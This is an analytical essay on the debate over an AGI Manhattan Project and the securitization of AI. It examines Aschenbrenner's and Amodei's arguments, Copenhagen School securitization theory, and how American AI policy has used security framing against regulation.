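# Arguments from AI Safety Researchers Against Securitizing AI and Against an AGI Manhattan Project

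## The proposals and the case for racing

An AGI Manhattan Project is a state-led or state-directed programme to build artificial general intelligence before rival states do. The name comes from the US wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all of them. Since 2024, some AI insiders and an official commission have argued that the United States should race China to build such systems. Many AI safety researchers and governance scholars think this would be a serious mistake. They object both to the programme and to securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

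AI safety researchers study how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because developers train these systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour, so nobody can look up what goals a system has. These researchers most fear loss of control, in which people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does. Governance scholars work on the laws, institutions and international agreements that might keep AI development safe. Some of the people who favour racing come from the same circles and share the same fear, so the dispute is much more about what to do about loss of control than about whether it could happen.

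### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays released in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety research document, which OpenAI saw as leaking sensitive information. He wrote with inside knowledge of the field and a financial stake in its progress, since he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays.

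His central prediction is that the US government will not leave superintelligence to start-ups. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system has helped novices make bioweapons or has hacked critical systems on its own. He expects "the Project" to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site and Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expects an "intelligence explosion" by 2028 or 2029, in which AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement, and superintelligence by 2030.

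Aschenbrenner envisions a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He doesn't expect literal nationalization, though he doesn't rule it out. Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project, and he suggests that this time the Senate should confirm the key officials. Abroad, he wants an alliance of democracies to pool its resources, as Churchill and Roosevelt did for the atomic bomb in their secret Quebec Agreement. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

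He insists that he is mainly predicting that the Project will happen, whether anyone likes it or not. But he also calls it the only sane option and thinks an earlier start would be better, so it seems fair to read him as recommending it too.

### The Commission's recommendation

Five months later, an official body endorsed the idea. Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 as an advisory body to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

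The Commission's recommendation included two specific actions. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and corresponding funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the government's highest priority rating for its orders. A manufacturer would have to fill a DX-rated order for data-centre equipment before its ordinary commercial orders.

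Neither action concerns safety. The Commission's definition of its goal also shifts. It describes AGI as "as good as or better than" human capabilities across all cognitive domains, then says it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is much closer to ASI than to AGI in the ordinary sense.

Two commissioners defended the idea in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it to his colleagues, said that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. When Axios asked how the Commission had weighed the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and that there were risks along the way which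 the country would have to confront. He was addressing who should have AGI, and barely touched on whether anyone would be able to control it.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, makes a proposal that overlaps with Aschenbrenner's but does not include a Manhattan Project. Under Amodei's "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.

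The coalition would use its lead as both stick and carrot. It would have military superiority, and it would offer a share in the benefits of AI to every country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would be isolated and would eventually do better by taking the same offer. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended with democracies on top. The plan needs close cooperation between companies and democratic governments, but the companies stay private.

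He was less certain than the phrase suggests. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. But he also said that America somehow had to guard against the dangers of its own systems at the same time, and that his best idea for doing both might be futile. By June 2026, Amodei was asking for binding AI regulation.

### The argument, premise by premise

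These authors differ in emphasis, but a single argument runs through most of what they write:

1. ASI is near.
2. Whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead so great that its holder could defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.
3. China will pursue it and is able to compete.
4. An agreement to hold back would not last, because breaking out of it would be too easy.
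5. A lead would buy time to make ASI safe.
6. A democracy should therefore get there first.

Aschenbrenner claims that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", with superintelligence soon after. He reasons that AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the roughly four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that another jump of that size would produce systems able to do AI research themselves. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later judged that by 21 May 2026 most of the technical and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, had gained support or were on course. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on superintelligence being close enough for today's decisions to affect who builds it, not on AGI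 arriving exactly in 2027.

The claim about military advantage comes mainly from another of Aschenbrenner's chapters, *The Free World Must Prevail*, which uses the 1991 Gulf War as its example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of some 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that ASI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, with billions of automated scientists and engineers working around the clock. On that assumption, a lead of one to three years in ASI would give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq, and a few months might be sufficient if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

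The Gulf War can't fully support the premise, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner recognizes this and argues separately that the advantage would probably be great enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could slip behind enemy lines to locate and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is conjecture about weapons that do not exist, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow progress. But he argues that the leader would need only a few decades' worth of ordinary progress, delivered very quickly.

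When it comes to China, Aschenbrenner is careful to say "if and when". In 2024 he rated Chinese models as at best comparable to those of the second tier of American labs. But he thought China had a clear path to catching up once its leaders took AGI seriously, and the path had two parts:

- China could outbuild the United States. It could already make chips at the 7-nanometre scale, which he considered good enough, and he put the performance per dollar of Huawei's AI chip at only two to three times worse than that of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He expected electric power to be the tighter limit on the largest computing clusters, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.
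- China could steal what it lacked. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to keep a large lead in algorithms, worth perhaps a tenfold or even hundredfold difference in computing power, but he thought their security so poor that Chinese spies could take the algorithms, or the finished model, more or less at will.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security problems of a national programme, similarly argues that China has the talent, the energy and, for now, the access to chips to be a genuine competitor. Kuiken made a more precautionary argument, telling Axios that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China is, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them.

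Newer evidence supports the part about capability. In a joint report from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that openly downloadable Chinese models perform close to the frontier and are already widely used across the American economy. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which fits rather well with Aschenbrenner's expectation of copying. But the committee describes a state strategy of spreading cheap models abroad so that other countries come to depend on them. A government can do that without any plan to build ASI, so the finding only indirectly supports the claim that China will pursue it.

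The premise about agreements is perhaps the most important one for the critics, because if it is wrong, there is an alternative to racing. "Breakout" means that one party abandons an agreement, probably in secret, and gets too far ahead for the others to respond. Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If they had kept almost none, a small crash programme could have overturned the balance. He thinks an agreement on ASI would be like this second case, but worse, because the technology would be changing so fast.

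Aschenbrenner also argues that a government that believes in ASI strongly enough to fear an accident will see what it could gain by winning. Both sides would therefore be most tempted to cheat just when they both take the danger seriously. This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on premise 2, because cheating would be worth less if a few months' lead were worth less. He doesn't reject all agreements, but he wants the United States to wait until it is clear that America will win, and then offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules.

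Premise 5 bears most directly on worries about loss of control. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may need to stop for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that their systems are safe, or to move much of their computing power from making systems more capable to aligning them. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be a year and a half ahead. If its lead were only two months, the same pause would leave it four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause. On this view, a tight race is the worst case for safety, and the remedy is to pull further ahead. This depends on the leader actually using its lead for safety.

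Anthropic made a related argument in May 2026, using two scenarios for 2028. In one, America keeps its advantage in computing power and democracies set the norms for AI. The company thinks successful talks with China on safety are most likely in this scenario.

Aschenbrenner argues that a democracy should lead because ASI could make a dictatorship permanent. Every past dictatorship has depended on soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order, and robotic forces under one leader's control would remove that check. AI systems could also watch each citizen for signs of dissent. He says his argument doesn't rest on American values being better. He doesn't know what the right values are, and wants to keep the means of finding and correcting mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would destroy. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently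 favour democracy or peace, and notes that AI is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which are major tools of autocrats.

### Why a state programme

None of the six premises mentions a government programme. Someone could accept them all and still want private companies to do the work, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. Aschenbrenner therefore needs further arguments for the Project, and he offers several.

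One argument is that a private company probably could not protect its models once stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. He thinks this is enough by itself to make a government project necessary. Another is that if ASI is the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive who controls it could overthrow the government, and democracies long ago decided that elected governments should control the military. He argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for a long time, while the special governance structures of AI labs failed the first time they were tested. His safety argument is that rival start-ups would have to coordinate before any of them could use the national lead to slow down for safety, and he doubts that they would.

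He writes that he is not confident a government project would be competent, but that the alternative seems closer to "praying for the best". These arguments are best kept separate from the six premises, because an objection to state control of ASI may not weaken the case for racing.

### What Washington has adopted

American officials have taken up the Manhattan Project comparison more readily than the proposed programme itself. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called AI "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, in which he described America as in a race for global technology dominance and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

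The Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI in science, rather than an AGI Manhattan Project. The executive order that launched it put the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific datasets, field-specific AI models and robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

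The order never uses the words "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". It doesn't merge any labs or move their researchers to a secure site, and companies take part through research partnerships. The Commission had asked Congress for dedicated funding and multiyear contracting authority, whereas Trump's order depends on whatever Congress appropriates. The two projects do overlap. The platform includes computing power for training large models, and one of the order's stated aims is to speed up AI development as well as science. A later administration could perhaps turn the project towards AGI, but nobody has instructions to do so now.

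The Commission has continued to press Congress on AI. Its 2025 report urged a sweeping initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Commission released its next report, with 30 recommendations, on 18 November 2026. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as the main themes. The topics of the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* include the "AI tech stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished applications.

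As far as the public record shows, neither Congress nor the president has authorised a programme to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed safeguards for such a programme in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but she treated it as a scenario to prepare for and described AI development as mainly private, with minimal oversight. Dubach found in May 2026 that the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated the trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, for anything like the Project. Aschenbrenner's window for the Project runs to 2028, so his prediction has not yet failed.

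## Securitization: how an issue becomes a matter of security

When the Commission asked for a DX rating, it was asking the government to set ordinary commercial rules aside for AI. Securitization theory describes how people come to accept requests like that. It comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. Many critics of the race with China draw on the theory.

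In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected to how his colleagues argued about security. Some wanted to widen the idea from armies to the environment, welfare and migration, and others opposed this. Both sides assumed that security was a real condition in the world and that more of it was always better. Wæver dropped both assumptions and looked at what people do when they call something a security problem.

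Wæver concluded that officials who call something a matter of security perform a speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describing something, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. They claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block a development. The claim is powerful because the state's survival is supposedly at stake, and survival has to come first because all other questions become irrelevant if the state stops being sovereign. In this early version of the theory, elites have nearly all the power, since something is a security problem when they declare it to be one. Wæver admits that they can easily abuse this.

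Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in *Security* (1998), where they treat security as a type of politics that can arise around many kinds of issue. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors they covered: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. The book also gives the listeners a larger part. In its definition, which E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes, an actor stages an issue as an existential threat and so "generates endorsement of emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". A full securitization has four steps:

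1. A securitizing actor, who has enough standing for people to believe the warning, declares a threat.
2. The actor says that the threat endangers the survival of a referent object, such as a state.
3. The actor offers a way out that involves breaking normal rules.
4. An audience accepts that breaking them is justified.

Until the audience accepts that the issue is a security threat, there is only a "securitizing move". If the audience rejects the move, the securitization has failed, as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains.

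Aschenbrenner's essays fit the first three steps fairly well. He has some standing as a former insider, and he presents the Project as the solution to a threat to national survival. The fourth step has not happened, because Congress has not agreed to pay for the Project.

Scholars disagree about what must happen before a securitization is complete. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, the security scholar Rita Floyd distinguishes "merely" rhetorical securitization, in which an audience accepts the threat, from full securitization, in which someone also changes their behaviour because of it. By her standard, even if Congress believed Aschenbrenner, AI would not be fully securitized until the government acted.

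### What the examples show

In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin, illustrates the theory with recent history. Governments locked people in their homes to fight COVID-19, used mass surveillance and detention without trial against Islamist terrorism, and went to war against communism in Vietnam. People accepted measures they would normally have found outrageous. Yet many other diseases never led to lockdowns, and white nationalist terrorism in the United States never provoked the same level of surveillance. A successful securitization also doesn't prove that the danger was existential, since the United States won the Cold War even though Vietnam became communist.

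He also imagines that country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the pollution kills an average of ten of B's citizens a year. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the plant. If A instead fired a missile that killed five of B's citizens, bombing the launch site would seem like a real possibility. The plant would kill more people, but only the missile looks like a matter of security. Critical Legal Thinking similarly compares traffic deaths with terrorism.

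The two cases show that the number of deaths doesn't determine what becomes a security issue, but they don't show that the difference is arbitrary. A missile is evidence that A is willing to attack, and the next one might kill far more than five people, whereas the harm from the plant is fairly predictable. Wæver describes security as a contest between wills and reports Buzan's point that environmental threats are generally unintentional. B's government would find it hard to securitize the plant.

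### Ordinary politics, risk and desecuritization

Most issues never become matters of security. Governments weigh their benefits and drawbacks, people with different values bargain over them, and the losers can try again later. Securitization theorists call this normal politics.

*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) argues that governments can instead treat an issue as a risk. Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm, such as an army preparing to invade, and uses "risk" for the conditions that make harm possible. Governments that "riskify" an issue try to manage those conditions through long-term precaution, without an enemy to defeat or an emergency to end. Corry developed the idea by rereading work on climate change, an issue that other scholars had described as securitized.

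*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a similar three-way distinction to study how American institutions talk about AI. The table below follows the paper's version, with the power plant added as an example.

| | Normal politics | Riskification | Securitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people see the issue | Something to govern and adjust | Conditions that could lead to harm | A direct threat to the survival of something they value |
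| Aim | The best trade-off with other goods | Better governance and more resilience | Defence against the threat |
| What it justifies | Compromise | Precaution, including safety margins | Exceptional measures, including secrecy |
| The power plant | The countries negotiate compensation | They agree on emission limits and monitoring | Country B bombs the plant |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle category "risk-based securitization", while Corry insists that it isn't securitization. The distinction matters because if precaution counts as securitization, then so do most of the safety rules that AI safety researchers want, and a blanket objection to securitizing AI would apply to their own proposals. Corry's narrower usage avoids this problem, though he says riskification has dangers of its own.

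An issue can also move back from emergency treatment to ordinary debate, which Wæver calls desecuritization. His main example is Cold War Europe. The communist governments of Eastern Europe saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a possible threat, which gave them an excuse for repression. Western supporters of détente, such as the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, thought these governments would relax only if they felt safer. Brandt and the other supporters therefore accepted the existing order for the time being and tried to turn threats into ordinary disagreements.

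Desecuritization came much more suddenly in 1989. The regimes had lost confidence in themselves, and when the crisis came nobody wanted to be the one to call for order. Wæver thinks détente had arguably softened these societies enough to make this possible, but he doesn't treat it as the direct cause.

Wæver sums up the general lesson as "less security, more politics!" In his vocabulary, security and insecurity both involve a threat and differ only in whether anyone has a response to it. He would prefer that people could deal with an issue without thinking of it as a threat.

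### How a security framing crowds out other options

Wæver cites Elizabeth Ferris's account of migration in Europe, where talk of security threats was crowding out an older view of immigration as a humanitarian or domestic economic issue. Critics of racing expect something similar to happen with AI. Together, Wæver, Futerman and others describe a sequence of effects, each of which is an empirical claim that could be false.

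An issue begins to become a matter of security when survival outranks ordinary trade-offs. A government can normally weigh a technology's benefits against its costs, but any ordinary cost looks small next to the end of the state. Deogin argues that most technologies stay within cost-benefit politics, which is why they lead neither to an international pause nor to a Manhattan Project. If officials waived spending limits or safety rules for AI without estimating the possible costs, that would support this claim. The claim would be weaker if they called AI existential but still let it lose ordinary budget fights.

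Frightening language is evidently not enough to turn an issue into a matter of security, and climate change is a fairly good example. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Methmann and Rothe found that apocalyptic language about the climate rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly supported routine risk management.

Secrecy then limits who may speak. Open debate looks dangerous if a rival is listening, and people without a security clearance can't check the claims on which policy depends. In her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*, Floyd gives the example of Prism, a programme that gave American and British intelligence agencies access to millions of emails and live chats. The public learned about it in 2013 because Edward Snowden leaked the documents. President Obama replied that Prism was targeted and had prevented some fifty terrorist attacks, claims most citizens had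 no way to verify.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects state-built AGI to work in a similar way, with developers answering to the state instead of to outside regulators and the public. Max derives this prediction from a classification of possible systems, so it isn't evidence by itself. It would be supported if safety research that used to be published became classified, and if outside evaluators lost access to models. If researchers inside a national programme could still publish bad news, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

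Security agencies may also take over the issue. Wæver quotes Richard Moss, who warned that the powerful, centralized organizations that suit an armed attack are badly suited to most environmental problems. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) also warns that linking climate change to security could legitimize bigger military budgets without tackling the causes of warming. Both are arguments about what might happen. Testing them would mean checking whether money and authority actually moved away from civilian bodies, and whether the agencies that gained them had the right skills. COVID-19 suggests that a takeover isn't inevitable, since in many countries health authorities kept a leading role throughout the emergency.

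Even without a takeover, attention can shift abroad. Wæver notes that security thinking tends to divide the world into "us" and "them", which draws attention away from a country's own contribution to a problem. In the case of AI, the US government would worry more about a Chinese lab than about an accident in an American one.

Once the threat is a rival, slowing down looks like surrender. Wæver takes this reasoning from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Entering a war is a political decision, but after that each side has to fight to win, and its first impulse is to "throw forward all forces". Wæver argues that the same logic can apply to contests without fighting. Deogin extends this to AGI, arguing that if leaders believe supremacy is essential to the state's survival, they will race even without a serious competitor. He therefore doubts Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead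 and use it for safety later, because securitized issues don't normally work that way.

This step depends on what people think the threat is. The COVID-19 lockdowns were emergency measures that consisted almost entirely of stopping activities, and a government that saw AI itself as the threat might respond with a pause. Rivals can also show restraint, as the American and Soviet arms cuts showed. The strongest evidence for Futerman's view would be leaders who dropped their support for a pause or a safety test because of China, without learning anything new about the risks.

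Finally, the institutions created in an emergency are hard to dismantle, because people whose careers and contracts depend on them have reasons to keep the emergency going. Floyd points out that governments restricted civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that, judging by Snowden's documents, no end was in sight more than ten years later. But terrorism hadn't ended either, so this doesn't clearly show whether emergency powers last after officials agree that the danger has passed. The lockdowns didn't last, but they were a large and obvious burden on nearly everyone, which probably made them easier to end than surveillance that most people never notice. A secret AI programme would also go largely unnoticed, so it would be more like the surveillance.

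The evidence for every part of this sequence is hard to interpret, because a real danger could cause both the alarming language and the emergency measures, and then the framing would explain very little. To separate the effect of the framing from that of the danger, researchers need similar dangers with different framings, or one danger before and after its framing changed. Futerman's contrast between Islamist and white nationalist terrorism attempts this, but the attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, and no white nationalist attack in the United States has killed anywhere near that many. *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, an E-International Relations essay on climate policy, has the same problem. It blames security language for reducing climate change to a question of national interest, but states would surely have pursued their national interests in climate talks anyway.

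### Criticisms of the theory

Perhaps the most obvious objection is that the theory underrates material facts. If a security problem is whatever elites declare it to be, a real danger seems no different from an invented one. But Wæver does give material facts a role. He says that a state facing a foreign army needs adequate military strength as well as the right words. The Copenhagen School also recognizes "facilitating conditions" that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed. These include features of the threat itself, so tanks on the border are easier to securitize than a rumour about them.

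The better reply is that the theory is about why people accept a claim, whether the claim is true or false. But this limits how critics of racing can use the theory, because showing that Aschenbrenner securitizes AI does not show that he is wrong about China. Researchers who warn about loss of control may also be securitizing AI, and their warnings may still be correct.

A second objection is that the theory is vague about the audience. Stritzel (2007) sees a central tension in it. If saying "security" is itself the act that securitizes an issue, the audience's agreement shouldn't matter much, but if the audience decides, saying it is only an attempt. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, also finds too little in the theory about audiences and facilitating conditions. Max gives an example from AI. American officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI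 hardware as a security threat, but European companies, voters and policymakers may not all accept this, and it isn't clear whose acceptance would count.

Vuori defends the speech-act approach, arguing that it can account for context and that it keeps responsibility with the people who choose to speak in security terms. This is a good reason to study speakers, but it doesn't identify the audience. A practical way to identify the audience is to ask who can authorize the measure. For an AGI Manhattan Project, that would include Congress, which controls the money, and probably the companies whose staff and computing power the government would need.

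The theory also fits some issues poorly. McDonald calls it too narrow because it concentrates on the speech of dominant actors, on the moment when they intervene, and on threats as the only source of ideas about security. An issue might instead become securitized gradually, through the routine work of officials who never announce an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that practice as well as speech can securitize an issue.

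Corry's concept of riskification puts another group of awkward cases, such as climate change, in a separate category. But if scholars can describe every alarming speech that isn't followed by emergency measures as either a failed move or riskification, nothing can count against the theory. They need to say in advance what they would accept as an emergency measure.

The last major criticism is that securitization scholars tend to assume securitization is bad. Nyman's *What is the value of security?* describes a long-running debate about whether security is good and whether security politics has good results. In *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on Floyd's book, the criminologist Ian Loader compares the field to research on moral panics. He writes that scholars in both fields usually suggest that the public reaction is out of proportion, but seldom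 explain how anyone would know.

Floyd agrees that securitization is dangerous. She quotes the criminologist Lucia Zedner, who compared security to a fire engine that may run people down in its rush to reach the fire. But there are sometimes fires, and Floyd thinks scholars need a way to tell when the rush is justified. She adapts one from just war theory, the long tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible. On her account, it is permissible to securitize an issue if it meets five conditions:

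1. The threat is real, existential and sufficiently probable.
2. The referent object deserves protection. A political order qualifies if it meets its members' basic human needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect it.
4. The expected good of protecting it is greater than the expected harm from securitization.
5. Securitization has a reasonable chance of success, and a better chance than less harmful alternatives.

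She adds that once an issue is securitized, the measures must address only the threat in question, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Leaders must also desecuritize the issue once they have neutralized the threat, or immediately if the securitization was unjust from the start.

Supporters of racing could make some use of these conditions. Floyd holds that, among states, only democracies can be just referent objects, because only they protect their citizens' autonomy. This fits Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead. It would be harder for supporters to show that Chinese ASI is a probable threat to American survival, that a race wouldn't create a greater danger through loss of control, and that an agreement to hold back would be less likely to work than racing.

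Even then, Floyd would say only that the United States is permitted to securitize AI. In a later book chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, she argues that securitization becomes a duty only after less harmful options have failed in practice. She makes an exception when the evidence is already clear and it is too late for diplomacy, as with ballistic missiles in flight. Aschenbrenner predicts that an agreement with China would break down, but by Floyd's standard governments would normally have to try one before calling racing a duty.

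## What security framing has done in American AI policy

In 2025, many Americans who described AI as a matter of national security used that description to resist regulation and speed up development, as one would expect if security framing crowds out other options. But in June 2026, the US government used national security powers to take two of the most capable American models offline worldwide, which is hard to describe as speeding up development.

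### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used their distinction between normal politics, risk and threat in a critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language shapes the way people understand an issue. They chose 25 texts from three groups: US government institutions, American technical organizations and experts (including Aschenbrenner), and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. Each text had to come through an established channel from someone with authority or recognized expertise. The researchers then tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", counted how often each code appeared, and noted which codes appeared together.

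Two official documents show the contrast they found. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of all the codes and "militarization" 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%, and the commissioners referred to China 696 times.

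The counts of codes that appeared together bear more directly on crowding out. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Risk" was a more common code, but the gap remains after accounting for that. "Regulation" accompanied "risk" about 6% of the time, "threat" about 2% and "adversary" about 0.4%. When these institutions wrote about AI as a contest with an enemy, they rarely discussed regulating AI in the same passage.

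Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the framing depends mainly on the kind of institution. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries because that is their job, while civilian departments apply their existing regulatory tools to AI. Perceived competition with China also encourages threat language. Party may matter too, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order treats AI mostly as a risk to manage.

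The first of these explanations weakens the study as evidence of crowding out. A national security commission would probably write little about regulation however it described the danger, so the type of institution could explain both the threat language and the lack of attention to regulation. The researchers also picked government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their counts can't show how common security language is in American policy overall. They didn't measure what happened after publication. Their claims about consequences, such as less caution and more difficulty reaching international agreements, come from earlier scholarship and their own reasoning.

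That reasoning is more even-handed than the crowding-out claim. They argue that the effect of securitization depends mostly on how people describe the threat and which measures they choose. Requiring AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, for example, would also keep those models from terrorists. They add that many AI rules don't need a security justification. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, and drug makers and airlines have long faced similar requirements.

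### Security language against regulation

The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from the 2025 fight over regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should remove rules that slow its AI developers, because speed does more for its security than oversight and it can write better rules later from a position of strength.

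Abiri, a law professor, thinks the belief rests on three assumptions, and he rejects them all:

- **The lead will last.** He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Regulation slows developers down a lot.** He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation and may not carry over to AI.
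- **Speed makes the country safer overall.** He argues that deregulation would make disinformation, bioweapons and loss of control more likely, and that these would harm the deregulating country as well.

The shrinking gap is a good argument against expecting America to stay years ahead, but a weaker one against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

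Abiri shows that powerful people made the argument. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. He then ordered an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

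The White House invited comments on the plan and received more than 8,700, according to TechTarget. The submissions from the large AI companies are a useful worked example, because each company had to explain what it wanted from the government and why:

- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri quotes its argument that state AI laws could weaken the economy and "undermine" national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In its own summary of the proposals, OpenAI said people's freedom to use AI needed protection from autocratic powers and also from "layers of laws and bureaucracy".
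- Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It argued that a single national framework could focus on national security and leave room for innovation.
- Anthropic asked the government to clear away regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment. But it also asked federal agencies to build the capacity to test any powerful AI system for national security risks.

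Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* counted how often the companies' submissions used the word "safety". OpenAI's and Google's each ran to more than a dozen pages and used it once. Meta's never used it, and Anthropic's used it only in the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Platformer compared the way Anthropic presented AI risk as a national security issue to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter.

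These submissions show which arguments the companies expected to persuade the White House, but not whether those arguments worked. Officials had asked how to support American dominance without excessive regulation, and Vice President Vance had already warned against "hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI opened its submission with the sentence about dominance from Trump's order. The companies also had commercial reasons to oppose state laws, regardless of what China was doing. Abiri himself gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing about privacy, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

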